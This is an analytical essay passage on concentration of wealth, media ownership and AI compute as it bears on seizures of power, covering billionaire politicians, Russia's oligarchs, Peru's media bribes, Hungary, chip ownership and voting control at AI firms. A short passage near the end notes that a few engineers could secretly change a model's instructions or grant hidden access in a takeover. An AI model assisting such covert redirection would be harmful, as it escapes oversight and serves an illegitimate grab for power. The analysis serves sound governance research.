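| United States | 569 | 21 | 3.7% |
| Japan | 33 | 0 | 0% |

The share of billionaires who entered politics was about 29 per cent across all autocracies and 5 per cent across all democracies. Almost half of the billionaire politicians were in China, and without China the worldwide rate would fall to about 7 per cent. Most of those in China sat in two national assemblies that generally approve what party leaders have already decided. Krcmaric and colleagues suggest that billionaires in autocracies often take such posts to protect their property, meet useful officials or show loyalty to the ruler. A high count in an autocracy may well mean that the rich depend on the leader. In democracies, billionaires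 can donate, lobby or buy media companies without holding office, so a low count does not mean they lack influence.

When billionaires ran in direct elections, they won 158 of 198, or 80 per cent. They could pay for their own campaigns and choose favourable moments to run. The figure counts each term separately, so one popular incumbent can account for several victories. Nobody knows how the same people would have done without their money.

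Still, personal wealth can replace some of the people a politician would normally need. Andrej Babiš created and financed his own party in the Czech Republic and became prime minister. Silvio Berlusconi, who led Italy, had the further advantage of owning its largest private television station. Both men took office by winning elections, not by seizing power, but a party founder who also finances the party has even fewer people around him who could refuse him.

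The data come from the 2017 Forbes list, and the American rate has probably risen since. Good Authority describes how Donald Trump, after winning the 2024 election, chose billionaires for posts including deputy defense secretary and head of NASA, and asked Elon Musk to co-lead an effort to cut the government. Trump could dismiss them, so their appointments do not show that they had gained power independently of him.

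### Russia's oligarchs

Russia in the early 2000s is a good test of whether concentrated wealth protects its owners from the state. In the summer of 2003, a World Bank project identified who controlled about 1,700 large firms in 45 sectors. Interviewers asked banks, consultancies and other sources to name each firm's owners, then traced the chains of ownership through more than 500 intermediate owners. Guriev and Rachinsky used the results to rank the ultimate owners.

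The researchers found that 22 private groups, most of them led by one to three men, controlled 42 per cent of the employment and 39 per cent of the sales in the sample. If a group owned 60 per cent of a firm, the researchers credited it with only 60 per cent of the firm's workers, although it could run the whole firm. When they credited majority owners with all of a firm's workers and sales, the shares rose to 47 and 43 per cent. The sample consisted of the largest firms in large sectors, so these are not shares of the whole economy. Braguinsky also objects in *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia* that 22 groups are a small sample and that the study is mostly a snapshot.

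The ten largest groups owned 60.2 per cent of the Russian stock market, compared with less than 35 per cent in every continental European country and less than 10 per cent in the United States and Britain. Indonesia came close in the 1990s with 58 per cent, but that included 17 per cent held by the family of its dictator, Suharto.

Some of these men had been politically powerful in the 1990s. Before the 1996 election, Boris Yeltsin's government let favoured bankers run auctions for controlling stakes in big natural-resource companies. The bankers excluded rival bidders and awarded the stakes to themselves, in return for loans that the government never meant to repay. The scheme was supposed to secure the bankers' support for Yeltsin's re-election, which he won. It is probably the best evidence that a few fortunes helped an incumbent stay in power, although the government was creating some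 of those fortunes at the same time.

On 28 July 2000, soon after he became president, Putin met the leading oligarchs and offered to respect their property if they paid their taxes and did not use their political power against him. The richest of them, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, later criticised corruption in Putin's administration and supported opposition parties and independent media. The authorities arrested him in 2003, and he spent a decade in prison. Shares in his oil company, Yukos, fell to about a fifth of their earlier price. Guriev and Rachinsky concluded that the remaining oligarchs were still economically powerful but no longer had any political influence.

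The oligarchs had almost everything that a measure of wealth concentration could record, but Putin controlled the police and the prosecutors, and each oligarch had a great deal to lose by defending another. Putin also had public support. In a July 2003 poll, 88 per cent of Russians said that all large fortunes had been made illegally, and 77 per cent wanted at least a partial review of privatisation.

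Concentration may even have made Putin's task easier. He could state his terms to the leading owners in one meeting and show with one prosecution that he would enforce them. Threatening ten thousand owners of medium-sized businesses would have taken many more officials, although those owners would have found it harder to organise against him.

In 2003 the ruling party, United Russia, raised $150 million from oligarchs, roughly ten times what the pro-business opposition parties raised. Oligarchs also gave $10 million each to renovate a palace in St Petersburg, and some complained anonymously that they could not refuse. Once Putin could take away their companies, he controlled much of what they could do with their money. An analyst who counted them as separate members of the smallest sufficient group would therefore overestimate how many people he had to persuade.

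Billionaire wealth as a share of GDP does not reflect this change. It was 19 per cent in early 2004, a few months after Khodorkovsky's arrest, and almost 21 per cent just before the 2022 invasion, when the oligarchs had been politically weak for nearly two decades.

The Russian case does not rule out a seizure of power by the rich. Khodorkovsky was financing parties and media, not plotting a coup, so his defeat shows only that a huge fortune could not protect its owner from a determined president with working security services. Twenty-two groups facing a bankrupt government and an unpaid army might have done much better. A billionaire who wins the presidency may be able to appoint the prosecutors instead of having to defeat them.

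## Concentration of media ownership

Many rich people and many governments own newspapers or television stations. Someone seizing power can use news outlets to spread a message, such as Yoon's declaration of martial law, or to hide something, such as a bribe or a rigged election. A single large channel may be enough to spread a message, but hiding something requires every outlet that could reveal it to stay silent. The number of owners a plotter needs can differ greatly between the two cases, so no single measure of media concentration suits both.

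### Market shares and independent owners

*National Media Concentrations Compared* (Noam 2016) covers market shares in 13 industries and 30 countries up to 2013. Some industries, such as newspapers and film, produce content, while others, such as mobile-phone networks, carry it. Noam calculated the HHI for each industry and averaged the results, weighting each industry by its revenue. The average country scored 3,729. The United States had the lowest score, 1,389. China had the highest, about 9,700, because Noam treated all Chinese state enterprises as a single owner.

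He also wanted to give credit for small outlets, which offer the public an alternative even if few people use it. The Noam Index therefore divides an industry's HHI by the square root of n, the number of independent owners with at least 1 per cent of the market:

Noam Index = HHI ÷ √n

A market split equally among four newspapers has an HHI of 2,500 and a Noam Index of 1,250. If twelve new papers take 1 per cent each and the original four keep 22 per cent each, the HHI falls by about a fifth, to 1,948, but the Noam Index falls by three-fifths, to 487. The Noam Index's large drop makes sense if the danger is that a government will hide something, since it would have to silence sixteen newsrooms instead of four. It makes much less sense as a measure of the danger from propaganda, because the original four papers still have 88 per cent of the market.

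The result also depends on who counts as one owner. Italy had 52 outlets above the threshold but only 39 independent owners, partly because Silvio Berlusconi's family controlled three television networks, a book publisher and a film company. China had 17 owners if the state is counted as a single owner and 62 if each state enterprise is counted separately. The lower figure is more suitable for assessing a takeover by an incumbent leader who can give orders to all the state enterprises, while the higher one might be more suitable for assessing a coup by a faction that controls only some of them.

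A third measure, the Media Power Index, is for companies that operate in several industries. Noam squares a company's share of each industry, multiplies the result by that industry's share of all media revenue, and adds up the products. Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, had 45 per cent of multichannel television, 58 per cent of mobile telephony, 71.4 per cent of landlines and 42.2 per cent of internet provision. These industries earned $3.3 billion, $15.4 billion, $13 billion and $2.7 billion, out of $50.1 billion for all Australian media:

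(45² × 3.3 + 58² × 15.4 + 71.4² × 13 + 42.2² × 2.7) ÷ 50.1 ≈ 2,586

(Noam gives 2,577, presumably because he used unrounded figures.) Rupert Murdoch's Australian businesses together scored 433. Telstra might matter a great deal to a government that wanted to shut down the internet, but it is hard to believe that a telephone company had six times Murdoch's influence over the news.

Noam intended the power index to reveal cross-ownership, and it does for a single company. But his national score is the sum of all companies' scores, which equals the revenue-weighted average HHI. Suppose a country's only media industries are television and newspapers, with equal revenue. A family with 30 per cent of each would add 900 points to the national score. Two unrelated families, one with 30 per cent of television and the other with 30 per cent of newspapers, would add 450 points each, for the same total.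 Noam's pooled HHI, which treats all 13 of his industries as one market, distinguishes the two cases. The single family would have 30 per cent of the pooled market and add 900 points, while the two families would have 15 per cent each and add a total of 450.

*Analysis of Media Concentration* (Noam, 2016) is more relevant to politics because it covers six news media and weights them by the time people spend on their news. Average concentration on this measure fell from 3,338 in 2000 to 3,006 in 2013. Noam also found that industries with more expensive equipment were more concentrated, so a high score need not result from a political plan.

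### States and families

Market shares do not show whether an owner is likely to help the government. Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues (2001), in *Who Owns the Media?*, classified owners by type instead. They traced who controlled the voting rights in the five largest daily newspapers and the five largest television stations in each of 97 countries in 1999, using the same 20 per cent threshold as La Porta and colleagues.

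On average, the state controlled about 29 per cent of the newspapers and 60 per cent of the television stations, while families controlled 57 and 34 per cent respectively. Only 4 per cent of media enterprises had no controlling shareholder, probably because owning a news outlet brings fame and influence that controlling owners do not want to give up. A plotter who wants an outlet's help therefore usually needs the agreement of one family or one government, though the outlet's journalists may still refuse.

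Outlets classed as state-owned differ in how easily those in power can use them. Myanmar's armed forces directly controlled the country's second-largest television station, so a general could put an announcement on air by giving an order. The BBC also counts as state-owned, but its charter protects its independence, so a British prime minister would have to replace or intimidate the people who run it to use it the same way.

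The category of family ownership can understate an incumbent's influence over the media. Djankov and colleagues counted as private a Russian station whose owner, Boris Berezovsky, had close ties to President Yeltsin, and a Ukrainian station in which the deputy prime minister had a large stake. They reasoned that a change of government would break such ties. That is sensible in a study of state ownership, but an incumbent can use those ties while in office.

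Weighting outlets by audience can change measures of media ownership. In the Philippines, the state owned three of the five largest television stations, or 60 per cent, but those three had only 17.5 per cent of the viewing.

### Attention share and influence over elections

Even good audience figures for each outlet leave out what else its audience reads and watches. *Where do people get their news?* (Kennedy and Prat, 2019) illustrates this with an invented country with two television channels, two newspapers and two websites. Each outlet reaches a third of the population and has half of its own market. But one third of the population uses only the first channel, another third uses the second channel and one newspaper, and the rest use the other newspaper and both websites.

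An outlet's attention share is the average fraction of people's news consumption that goes to it. Someone who uses two sources gives each half of their attention.

| Source | Reach | Market share | Attention share | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First channel | 33% | 50% | 33% | 0.50 |
| Second channel | 33% | 50% | 17% | 0.20 |
| First newspaper | 33% | 50% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Second newspaper, and each website | 33% | 50% | 11% | 0.125 |

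The last column estimates how large a lead an owner could wipe out in an election between two candidates. Suppose candidate B would win a share s of the votes if all news were unbiased. An owner with attention share a supports candidate A and, in the worst case, takes the same fraction of B's voters away. B is left with (1 − a)s. The owner can just force a tie if this equals one half, so s = 1 / (2(1 − a)). B's lead would have been s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, which gives the formula for power:

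Power = a / (1 − a)

For the first channel, a is one third and s is 0.75. It could turn a 75–25 defeat into a tie, so its power is 0.50, or 50 percentage points. The second channel could only turn a 60–40 defeat into a tie.

Prat (2015), in *Media Power*, derived the formula as an upper limit. It assumes that people never notice the bias or switch to other outlets, and that rival outlets do not respond. If only a fraction ν of voters are that naive, power falls to νa / (1 − νa).

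Kennedy and Prat applied the measure to a 2017 survey of about 72,000 people in 36 countries. In the United States, the outlets they grouped under News Corp, including Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, had a power of 0.12, which implies an attention share of about 11 per cent. The Murdoch family could have turned a 56–44 defeat into a tie if every voter were naive, but could have overcome a lead of less than three points if a quarter of voters were.

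Facebook reached more Americans than News Corp in that survey, 52 per cent against 46, but had only half the power because its users also got news from many other places. Ranking companies by revenue gives a different order, since a company can earn a lot from entertainment without affecting what people know about the government. In Noam's data, the largest American content company was Comcast, with 9.3 per cent of the market. Prat used a 2012 survey to rank companies by power and put News Corp first, with 0.22, and Comcast second, with 0.15.

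The true effects are probably much smaller than the upper limits. When Prat adjusted his model to match a study of how Fox News affected voting, about 91 per cent of the voters in it were immune to manipulation. Even so, he estimated that News Corp had up to a 9 per cent chance of swinging a presidential election.

British regulators have used attention shares to judge a merger. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* recounts, Murdoch's 21st Century Fox tried to buy the broadcaster Sky in 2017. The European Commission saw no threat to competition. But the British competition authority found that Sky and News Corp together would have about 10 per cent of the country's attention to news, third behind the BBC and ITN. It recommended allowing the deal only if Fox sold Sky News.

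Attention share is a good measure of an owner's power to persuade, and it covers all kinds of media. But the surveys record which sources people used in the past week, not for how long, so Kennedy and Prat had to assume that people divide their time equally among those sources. The formula is also about elections, but a junta that has already cancelled the election needs people to stay at home, which may require much less persuasion.

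### The cost of silencing the press

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models how a leader might bribe the press to hide corruption. Suppose every outlet has proof that the leader is corrupt. She can offer each one a bribe, either cash or a policy that benefits its owner. If even one outlet publishes the proof, voters learn the truth and remove her.

Suppose an outlet would earn v from the story if no other outlet published it, but only v/6 if all six did. To keep the story quiet, the leader must pay each outlet at least v, because once five have agreed to stay silent, the sixth can earn the whole of v by publishing.

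Favours can also cost the leader more than they are worth to the outlet. Let τ be her cost of giving an outlet a dollar's worth of benefit. If there are n independent outlets and staying in office is worth r to her, she will buy their silence only if:

nτv < r

Suppose that in this model staying in office is worth $110 million to the incumbent, the story is worth $10 million, and τ is 2, so silencing each outlet costs $20 million. She can afford to silence five outlets. If there are six, each with a different owner, silencing them all would cost $120 million, so she bribes none of them and the story comes out.

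The value of τ measures an outlet's independence. It is low for most state-owned outlets and for private ones whose owners have other businesses that depend on the government. Until 2003, for example, the carmaker FIAT controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers, and it could benefit from limits on car imports or from new roads. In a version of the model where some outlets investigate better than others, the leader has to bribe only those that find the proof. Fifty websites that copy their news from three newspapers may therefore offer little more protection than the three newspapers alone.

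The evidence across countries fits the model but is weak. In 88 countries, leaders had been in office for an average of 10.8 years where the five largest papers had more than 75 per cent of the market, and 5.3 years where newspaper ownership was less concentrated. Besley and Prat warn against reading this as cause and effect. Their sample is nearly the same as that of Djankov and colleagues, which includes dictatorships whose leaders have many other ways to stay in power. The five largest papers might also have five different owners, and buying all of them would then be expensive.

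### The bribes in Peru

Peru in the 1990s provides unusually direct evidence of what it costs to buy the media's silence. President Alberto Fujimori carried out a self-coup in 1992, closing Congress and suspending the constitution. Elections later resumed, but his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, undermined the institutions meant to restrain the government. Montesinos made the people he bribed sign receipts, and he secretly filmed many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes paid between 1998 and 2000.

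| Whom he bribed | Typical monthly bribe | Monthly total | Whose help he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten more members of Congress |
| Senior judges | $5,000–10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges (a guess) | Three of the five judges in a Supreme Court decision |
| Television owners | $500,000–1.5 million at the three best-paid channels | Over $3 million | All the widely watched channels |

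Montesinos paid the largest channel about five times as much as he paid all the opposition politicians combined. For $500,000 a month, another channel let him review its news before broadcast and promised not to mention any candidate without his written approval.

McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on Peru's government. One reason they give for the large bribes to television channels is that a broadcast about a scandal could reach everybody at the same time. People are more willing to protest if they know others have seen the same evidence.

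The other reason is bargaining power. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed only ten of the 69 opposition members for a majority. If one asked for too much, he could turn to another. He persuaded twelve to change parties and paid five more to act as informants. But any popular channel that refused could expose him, however many of the others he had already bribed.

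The prices Montesinos paid are good evidence that television was the most expensive check to remove, but weaker evidence that it was the most important, partly because television owners were richer than judges and a few thousand dollars would not have swayed them. Television also required paying the fewest people. Montesinos bought five private broadcasters and a cable service, and the state already owned another channel. If dozens of families had owned popular channels, he might not have been able to afford them all.

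One owner who resisted, Baruch Ivcher, lost his channel. His Channel 2 broadcast reports about torture by the intelligence service and about Montesinos's income. In 1997 the government revoked his Peruvian citizenship, which the law required for owning a television channel, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months earlier. Control of a court thus helped Montesinos get control of a channel, though the seizure led to demonstrations in Lima and a condemnation by the US House of Representatives.

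Montesinos never bought Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers in a country of 28 million. It belonged to El Comercio, a newspaper whose owners valued its reputation highly. Montesinos had dismissed the paper because it printed only 80,000 copies, and may have thought the channel equally harmless.

In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a video of Montesinos paying another politician $15,000 to change sides, and played it at a press conference. Channel N showed it repeatedly. The bought channels then broadcast it too, despite threats from Montesinos, perhaps because too many people had heard about it for the channels to keep ignoring it. Fujimori and Montesinos soon fled the country.

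Channel N would have had a tiny attention share and might not have passed Noam's 1 per cent threshold. The story started there, although bringing down the government also required somebody to steal the tape and the congressman to release it. A measure that leaves out small outlets would have missed the channel's role.

### Pressure without ownership

Ivcher's case supports a common objection to measures of ownership, that a government may not need to own or buy an outlet if it can threaten the outlet's owners. Djankov and colleagues give examples. Malaysian newspapers had to renew their licences every year. Cameroon's government stopped advertising in private newspapers that criticised it. In Singapore, one family controlled 47 per cent of the votes in the company that published the five largest dailies, but the government had to approve the owners of special shares with 200 votes each.

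Ownership data therefore understate how much influence many governments have over the media. But they do show how many people a government would have to threaten and what those people could lose. As with Russia's oligarchs, a few owners with large interests outside the media may be easier to frighten than a hundred small owners.

The Media Pluralism Monitor, a project of the European University Institute, tries to cover both ownership and pressure. Experts in each country answer a questionnaire, and researchers turn the answers into risk scores from 0 to 100 per cent for legal protection, market plurality, political independence and social inclusiveness. Scores above about two-thirds count as high risk, and Hungary under Viktor Orbán scored in that range for political independence.

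### Hungary's pro-government media

Orbán's allies acquired many news outlets after he returned to power in 2010, and state advertising went mostly to friendly ones. In 2018 pro-government owners donated more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, KESMA, and the government exempted the deal from competition review. KESMA's outlets included all the regional daily newspapers. Mérték, a Hungarian research group, estimated that outlets under the ruling party's influence, including the public broadcaster, received almost 80 per cent of the money in the political news market.

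In April 2026 Orbán lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party after sixteen years in office. According to Prat's formula, he could not have lost if the 80 per cent figure had been a share of attention and every voter had been naive. When all voters are naive, an owner with more than half of all attention can defeat even a candidate whom everybody would otherwise support.

Revenue was probably a poor guide to attention, because subsidies and state advertising can keep an outlet in business even if few people trust or watch it. RTL, one of the two largest commercial television channels, remained independent, as did several popular news websites. Magyar became famous in February 2024 through an interview on the YouTube channel Partizán. The interview got more than two million views in a country of fewer than ten million people. He then campaigned through Facebook and in person. Many voters could also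 evidently judge prices and public services for themselves.

Orbán's media may have been useful to him despite the defeat. His party won large majorities in 2018 and 2022 with the help of many of the same outlets, and nobody knows how it would have done without them. But as in Peru, control of most of the media still left opponents with somewhere to be heard. The Monitor's high risk scores were compatible with both victory and defeat because they average many questions and do not show whether any independent channel can still reach a large audience.

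### Concentration in the United States

By late 2026, a few families and founders controlled several of the largest American news organisations and platforms. The Murdochs controlled Fox News and The Wall Street Journal. David Ellison's company took over Paramount, the owner of CBS, in August 2025, and in February 2026 it agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN. His father, Larry Ellison, co-founded Oracle, which has a 15 per cent stake in the joint venture that took over TikTok's American business in January 2026. Elon Musk controlled X, and Mark Zuckerberg controlled Facebook and Instagram through his voting power at Meta.

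Attention shares make it easy to estimate the effect of a merger, because the shares of the two companies simply add up. In Kennedy and Prat's 2017 data, CBS had a power of 0.04 and CNN's owner had 0.05. These figures imply attention shares of about 3.8 and 4.8 per cent:

a = 0.038 + 0.048 = 0.086, so power = 0.086 / 0.914 ≈ 0.09

A common owner's power would therefore have been between Facebook's 0.06 and News Corp's 0.12. These figures are nearly ten years old and predate TikTok's arrival in the United States, so they are only a rough guide to the present.

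Hiding a story would be much harder than promoting one. Noam counted 59 independent owners of American content media, more than in any of the other 29 countries he studied. To hide a story, even an owner who controlled CBS, CNN and part of TikTok would have had to persuade or frighten dozens of others.

### Platforms and chatbots

Platforms complicate this count because much of the news people see on them comes from other sources. Kennedy and Prat treated Facebook and Google News as separate news sources, since a company can favour some stories by changing its algorithm. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay advises caution about comparing platforms with newspapers, because editors choose the stories in a newspaper, whereas what appears on Facebook depends on the user, the user's contacts and a secret algorithm. Chatbots make the problem worse because they can combine several newspapers'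 reports into one answer, and readers may not notice where the facts came from.

A platform and a newspaper also do not compete in the way that two newspapers do, because the platform's users see a story only if the newspaper publishes it and the platform shows it. Either company can therefore stop the story from reaching them. Suppose 60 per cent of a country gets all its news from one chatbot, which draws on fifty independent newspapers. The company that runs the chatbot could hide a story from those people without the newspapers' agreement, whereas Besley and Prat's model would imply that a leader has to buy all fifty owners to hide it.

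The other two-fifths could still read the story and tell their friends, as people did in Peru. How quickly the story would spread depends on how much the two groups talk to each other, and surveys of news consumption do not measure that.

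## Ownership and control of AI firms

The company behind a chatbot often does not own the computers that run it, and its investors may not be able to choose its board. Anthropic, for example, runs its Claude models mostly on chips owned by Amazon and Google. Investors hold most of its shares, a trust can fill most of its board seats, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the day-to-day orders. "Concentration in AI" can therefore refer to who owns the chips, who uses them, who owns the firms or who can give orders inside them. A country or an industry can be highly concentrated in one of these respects and much less so in another.

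### Who owns the chips

AI companies train and run their systems on specialised chips, whose capacity researchers call compute. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's compute, and that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

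Epoch AI estimates how many leading chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have produced, mostly from revenue and average prices. It then divides the chips among owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Because some chips are much faster than others, it converts them all into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, based on how many simple calculations each can perform per second. A million of the newest Google chips in the data count as about 2.3 million H100s.

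The method also has to allow for bulk discounts, since a company that pays less per chip gets more chips than its share of Nvidia's revenue suggests. If the largest customers make up a share h of the market and receive a discount d, Epoch AI multiplies their estimated chips by:

(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

With half the market and a 10 per cent discount, this is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Epoch AI runs its model many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and a range that contains 90 per cent of the results.

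Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) lists Epoch AI's totals for the five largest owners of AI compute. The table below adds Epoch AI's estimates for Elon Musk's xAI and the chip-rental company CoreWeave, and uses a world total of about 20 million H100 equivalents. The last column shows how much each owner adds to the HHI.

| Owner | H100 equivalents (millions) | Share (per cent) | Share squared |
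|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5 | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3 | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0 | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3 | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Everyone else | 4.35 | 21.8 | 0 to 91 |
| Total | 20 | 100 | 1,265 to 1,355 |

The lower total assumes that many tiny owners hold the rest, and the higher total assumes that a few owners as large as CoreWeave do. Either way, American merger authorities would call the market moderately concentrated, and the effective number of owners is between seven and eight. Yet Google, Microsoft and Amazon together own 55 per cent. Stead and Hobbs put those three companies' share at over two-thirds, but by these figures it takes the five largest owners to reach that level.

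The HHI would probably stay moderate even if the estimate for Google were badly wrong. Epoch AI's central estimate for the chips Google designs itself is almost 4 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Varying only that figure across the range puts the lower HHI total between 1,160 and 1,330.

Other uncertainties are harder to quantify. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the five companies' share as about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent, so the exact size of the increase deserves little weight. The estimates treat some jointly owned data centres as belonging to one company. They also leave out chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI puts at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents in 2024 and 2025. For comparison, its median estimate of the Nvidia compute that Chinese companies bought officially is 400,000 H100 equivalents.

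The figures are also a year old, and the world's stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of Google's chips to own. Epoch AI interprets a statement by the supplier as a target of about 600,000 chips in 2026. If each chip has the computing power of 2.3 H100s, that would be equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025.

### Who uses the chips

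Owners rent out much of this compute, so the companies that build the most advanced models can use a lot of it while owning very little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, regardless of who owned it.

| Developer | H100 equivalents (millions) | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
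| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | xAI |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running at the time, assuming chips take three months to install. The five developers would then have used about 38 per cent of the total, and OpenAI, the largest, about 11 per cent. The rest went to smaller developers, the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and other uses. Google's lead in chip ownership mostly disappears in these figures, because it rents out many of its chips and uses others for its search engine and advertising.

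The estimates vary a lot in quality. OpenAI disclosed how much electrical power its data centres could draw, and Epoch AI used that figure to estimate how many chips it had. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of its own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) acknowledges that the memo may be biased. Anthropic's reported spending on compute in 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, though its chips may have been cheaper and much of its growth may have come late in the year.

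An AI firm that rents chips gives their owners a possible veto. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic that contained about 470,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 40 per cent of the compute Anthropic was using. Anthropic has since agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, a competitor that is now part of SpaceX, the rocket company Elon Musk controls. The contract is worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

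A company that rents chips to an AI developer could break its contract and shut off the developer's models, but it would not gain the developer's researchers. A plotter who wanted to rely on Claude would normally need the cooperation of Anthropic and at least one chip owner, while a plotter relying on Google's Gemini models would need only Google. However, cloud companies also run other developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may have no operational control over that compute. In those cases, a plotter might not need the developer's cooperation.

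Neither table is therefore enough to count the companies that could refuse to take part. That also requires knowing which developer depends on which owner, and how quickly it could switch to another. Switching can be slow because developers write software for particular chips and sign multi-year contracts.

### Who controls the companies

Google has a quarter of the world's compute, and its two founders can outvote all the other shareholders of its parent company, Alphabet. That compute would matter less for a seizure of power if thousands of shareholders had to agree on how to use it. Alphabet is one of several technology firms that gave their founders shares with extra votes, typically 10 or 20 per share, as Fortune (2026) explains.

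Suppose a founder owns a fraction e of a company's shares, each with k votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder's share of the votes is:

ke / (ke + 1 − e)

Mark Zuckerberg owns 13 per cent of Meta, and his shares carry 10 votes each. The formula gives him 1.3 / (1.3 + 0.87), or 60 per cent, of the votes, which matches the figure in *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). If a founder's shares carry k votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder has a majority with more than 1 / (k + 1) of the shares. That is about 9.1 per cent with 10 votes per share and 4.8 per cent with 20.

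The next table summarises who has the final say at the main American developers. It includes Microsoft because the company owns so many chips and is a large shareholder in OpenAI.

| Firm | Who can outvote the other shareholders | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | The board, which Page and Brin can replace |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
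| Microsoft | Nobody alone | The board, which many shareholders elect |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, when choosing directors | The board, which the foundation appoints |
| Anthropic | The founders' company on most matters, under the listing plans | The board, most of whose members a trust can choose |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk | In effect, only Musk |

Musk's position is the strongest. Axios reports that he had 85.1 per cent of the votes at SpaceX before its stock-market listing. Fortune (2026) describes a letter from investors that gives him 79 per cent of the votes and 42 per cent of the equity, but either voting share is a large majority. Only holders of a special class of shares, Class B, can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he holds most of those shares.

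Musk would be hard to remove even if he sold much of his stake. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, pointed out that Class B shareholders elect 51 per cent of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an official filing for the listing, confirms that Musk can choose that majority through his Class B shares and the remaining directors through his majority of all votes.

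OpenAI is unusual because the right to choose its directors depends little on who owns it. After a restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the company and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, held about 26 per cent. If thousands of small shareholders owned the rest, the HHI for ownership would be about 1,400, which is moderate. But Fortune (2026) reports that a special share gives the foundation almost complete control over who sits on the board. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, says that only the foundation can appoint directors, although others can also remove them.

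The foundation is a weaker check than it may appear, because most of its directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise.

Anthropic divides these powers more. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of advisers who are neither employees nor investors, can elect most of the seven directors but has no claim on profits. Anthropic says the trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. People with established careers elsewhere may find it easier to refuse a chief executive, though a trustee who ignores the details could be just as easy to bypass. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If the founders receive 50.1 per cent of the vote on such questions, they could probably block a change but not necessarily make one alone.

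Compute looks much more concentrated when measured by chip ownership and voting control together than by the HHI. Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Musk can outvote all other shareholders at companies that owned about 39 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. They would still need employees to carry out any plan, and the companies were renting many of their chips to others. But they could replace directors who objected, a power nobody has at Microsoft or Amazon.

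Formal control can also fail. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. The employees had almost no votes, but the company would have been worth little without them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

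OpenAI's employees acted together to defend their chief executive against his board, which gives some reason to hope that staff would refuse to help with a seizure of power. However, it would be riskier to act together against a chief executive who could dismiss them. Staff would also need to know what was happening. A few engineers might be able to change a model's instructions or give someone secret access without telling the rest, and company filings do not list who has the authority to do so.

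### Firms tied to the state

Outside the United States, the owner of an AI firm may be hard to separate from the government. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok and one of China's most popular chatbots, is privately owned. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, owns about a fifth of the shares, and foreign investors own most of the rest. But in 2021 a company owned by Chinese state bodies bought 1 per cent of one of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiaries and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

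A measure based on profits would barely register that stake. Even a measure based on board seats would understate the state's influence, because the Communist Party can put pressure on a Chinese executive without owning any shares. Epoch AI's category for China could lead readers to overestimate the state's influence if they take it to mean compute owned by the government. It covers all companies based in mainland China, and Epoch AI warns against that reading. As with Noam's count of Chinese media owners, it might still make sense to treat those companies as one owner when studying an incumbent takeover, but not when studying a coup by one faction.

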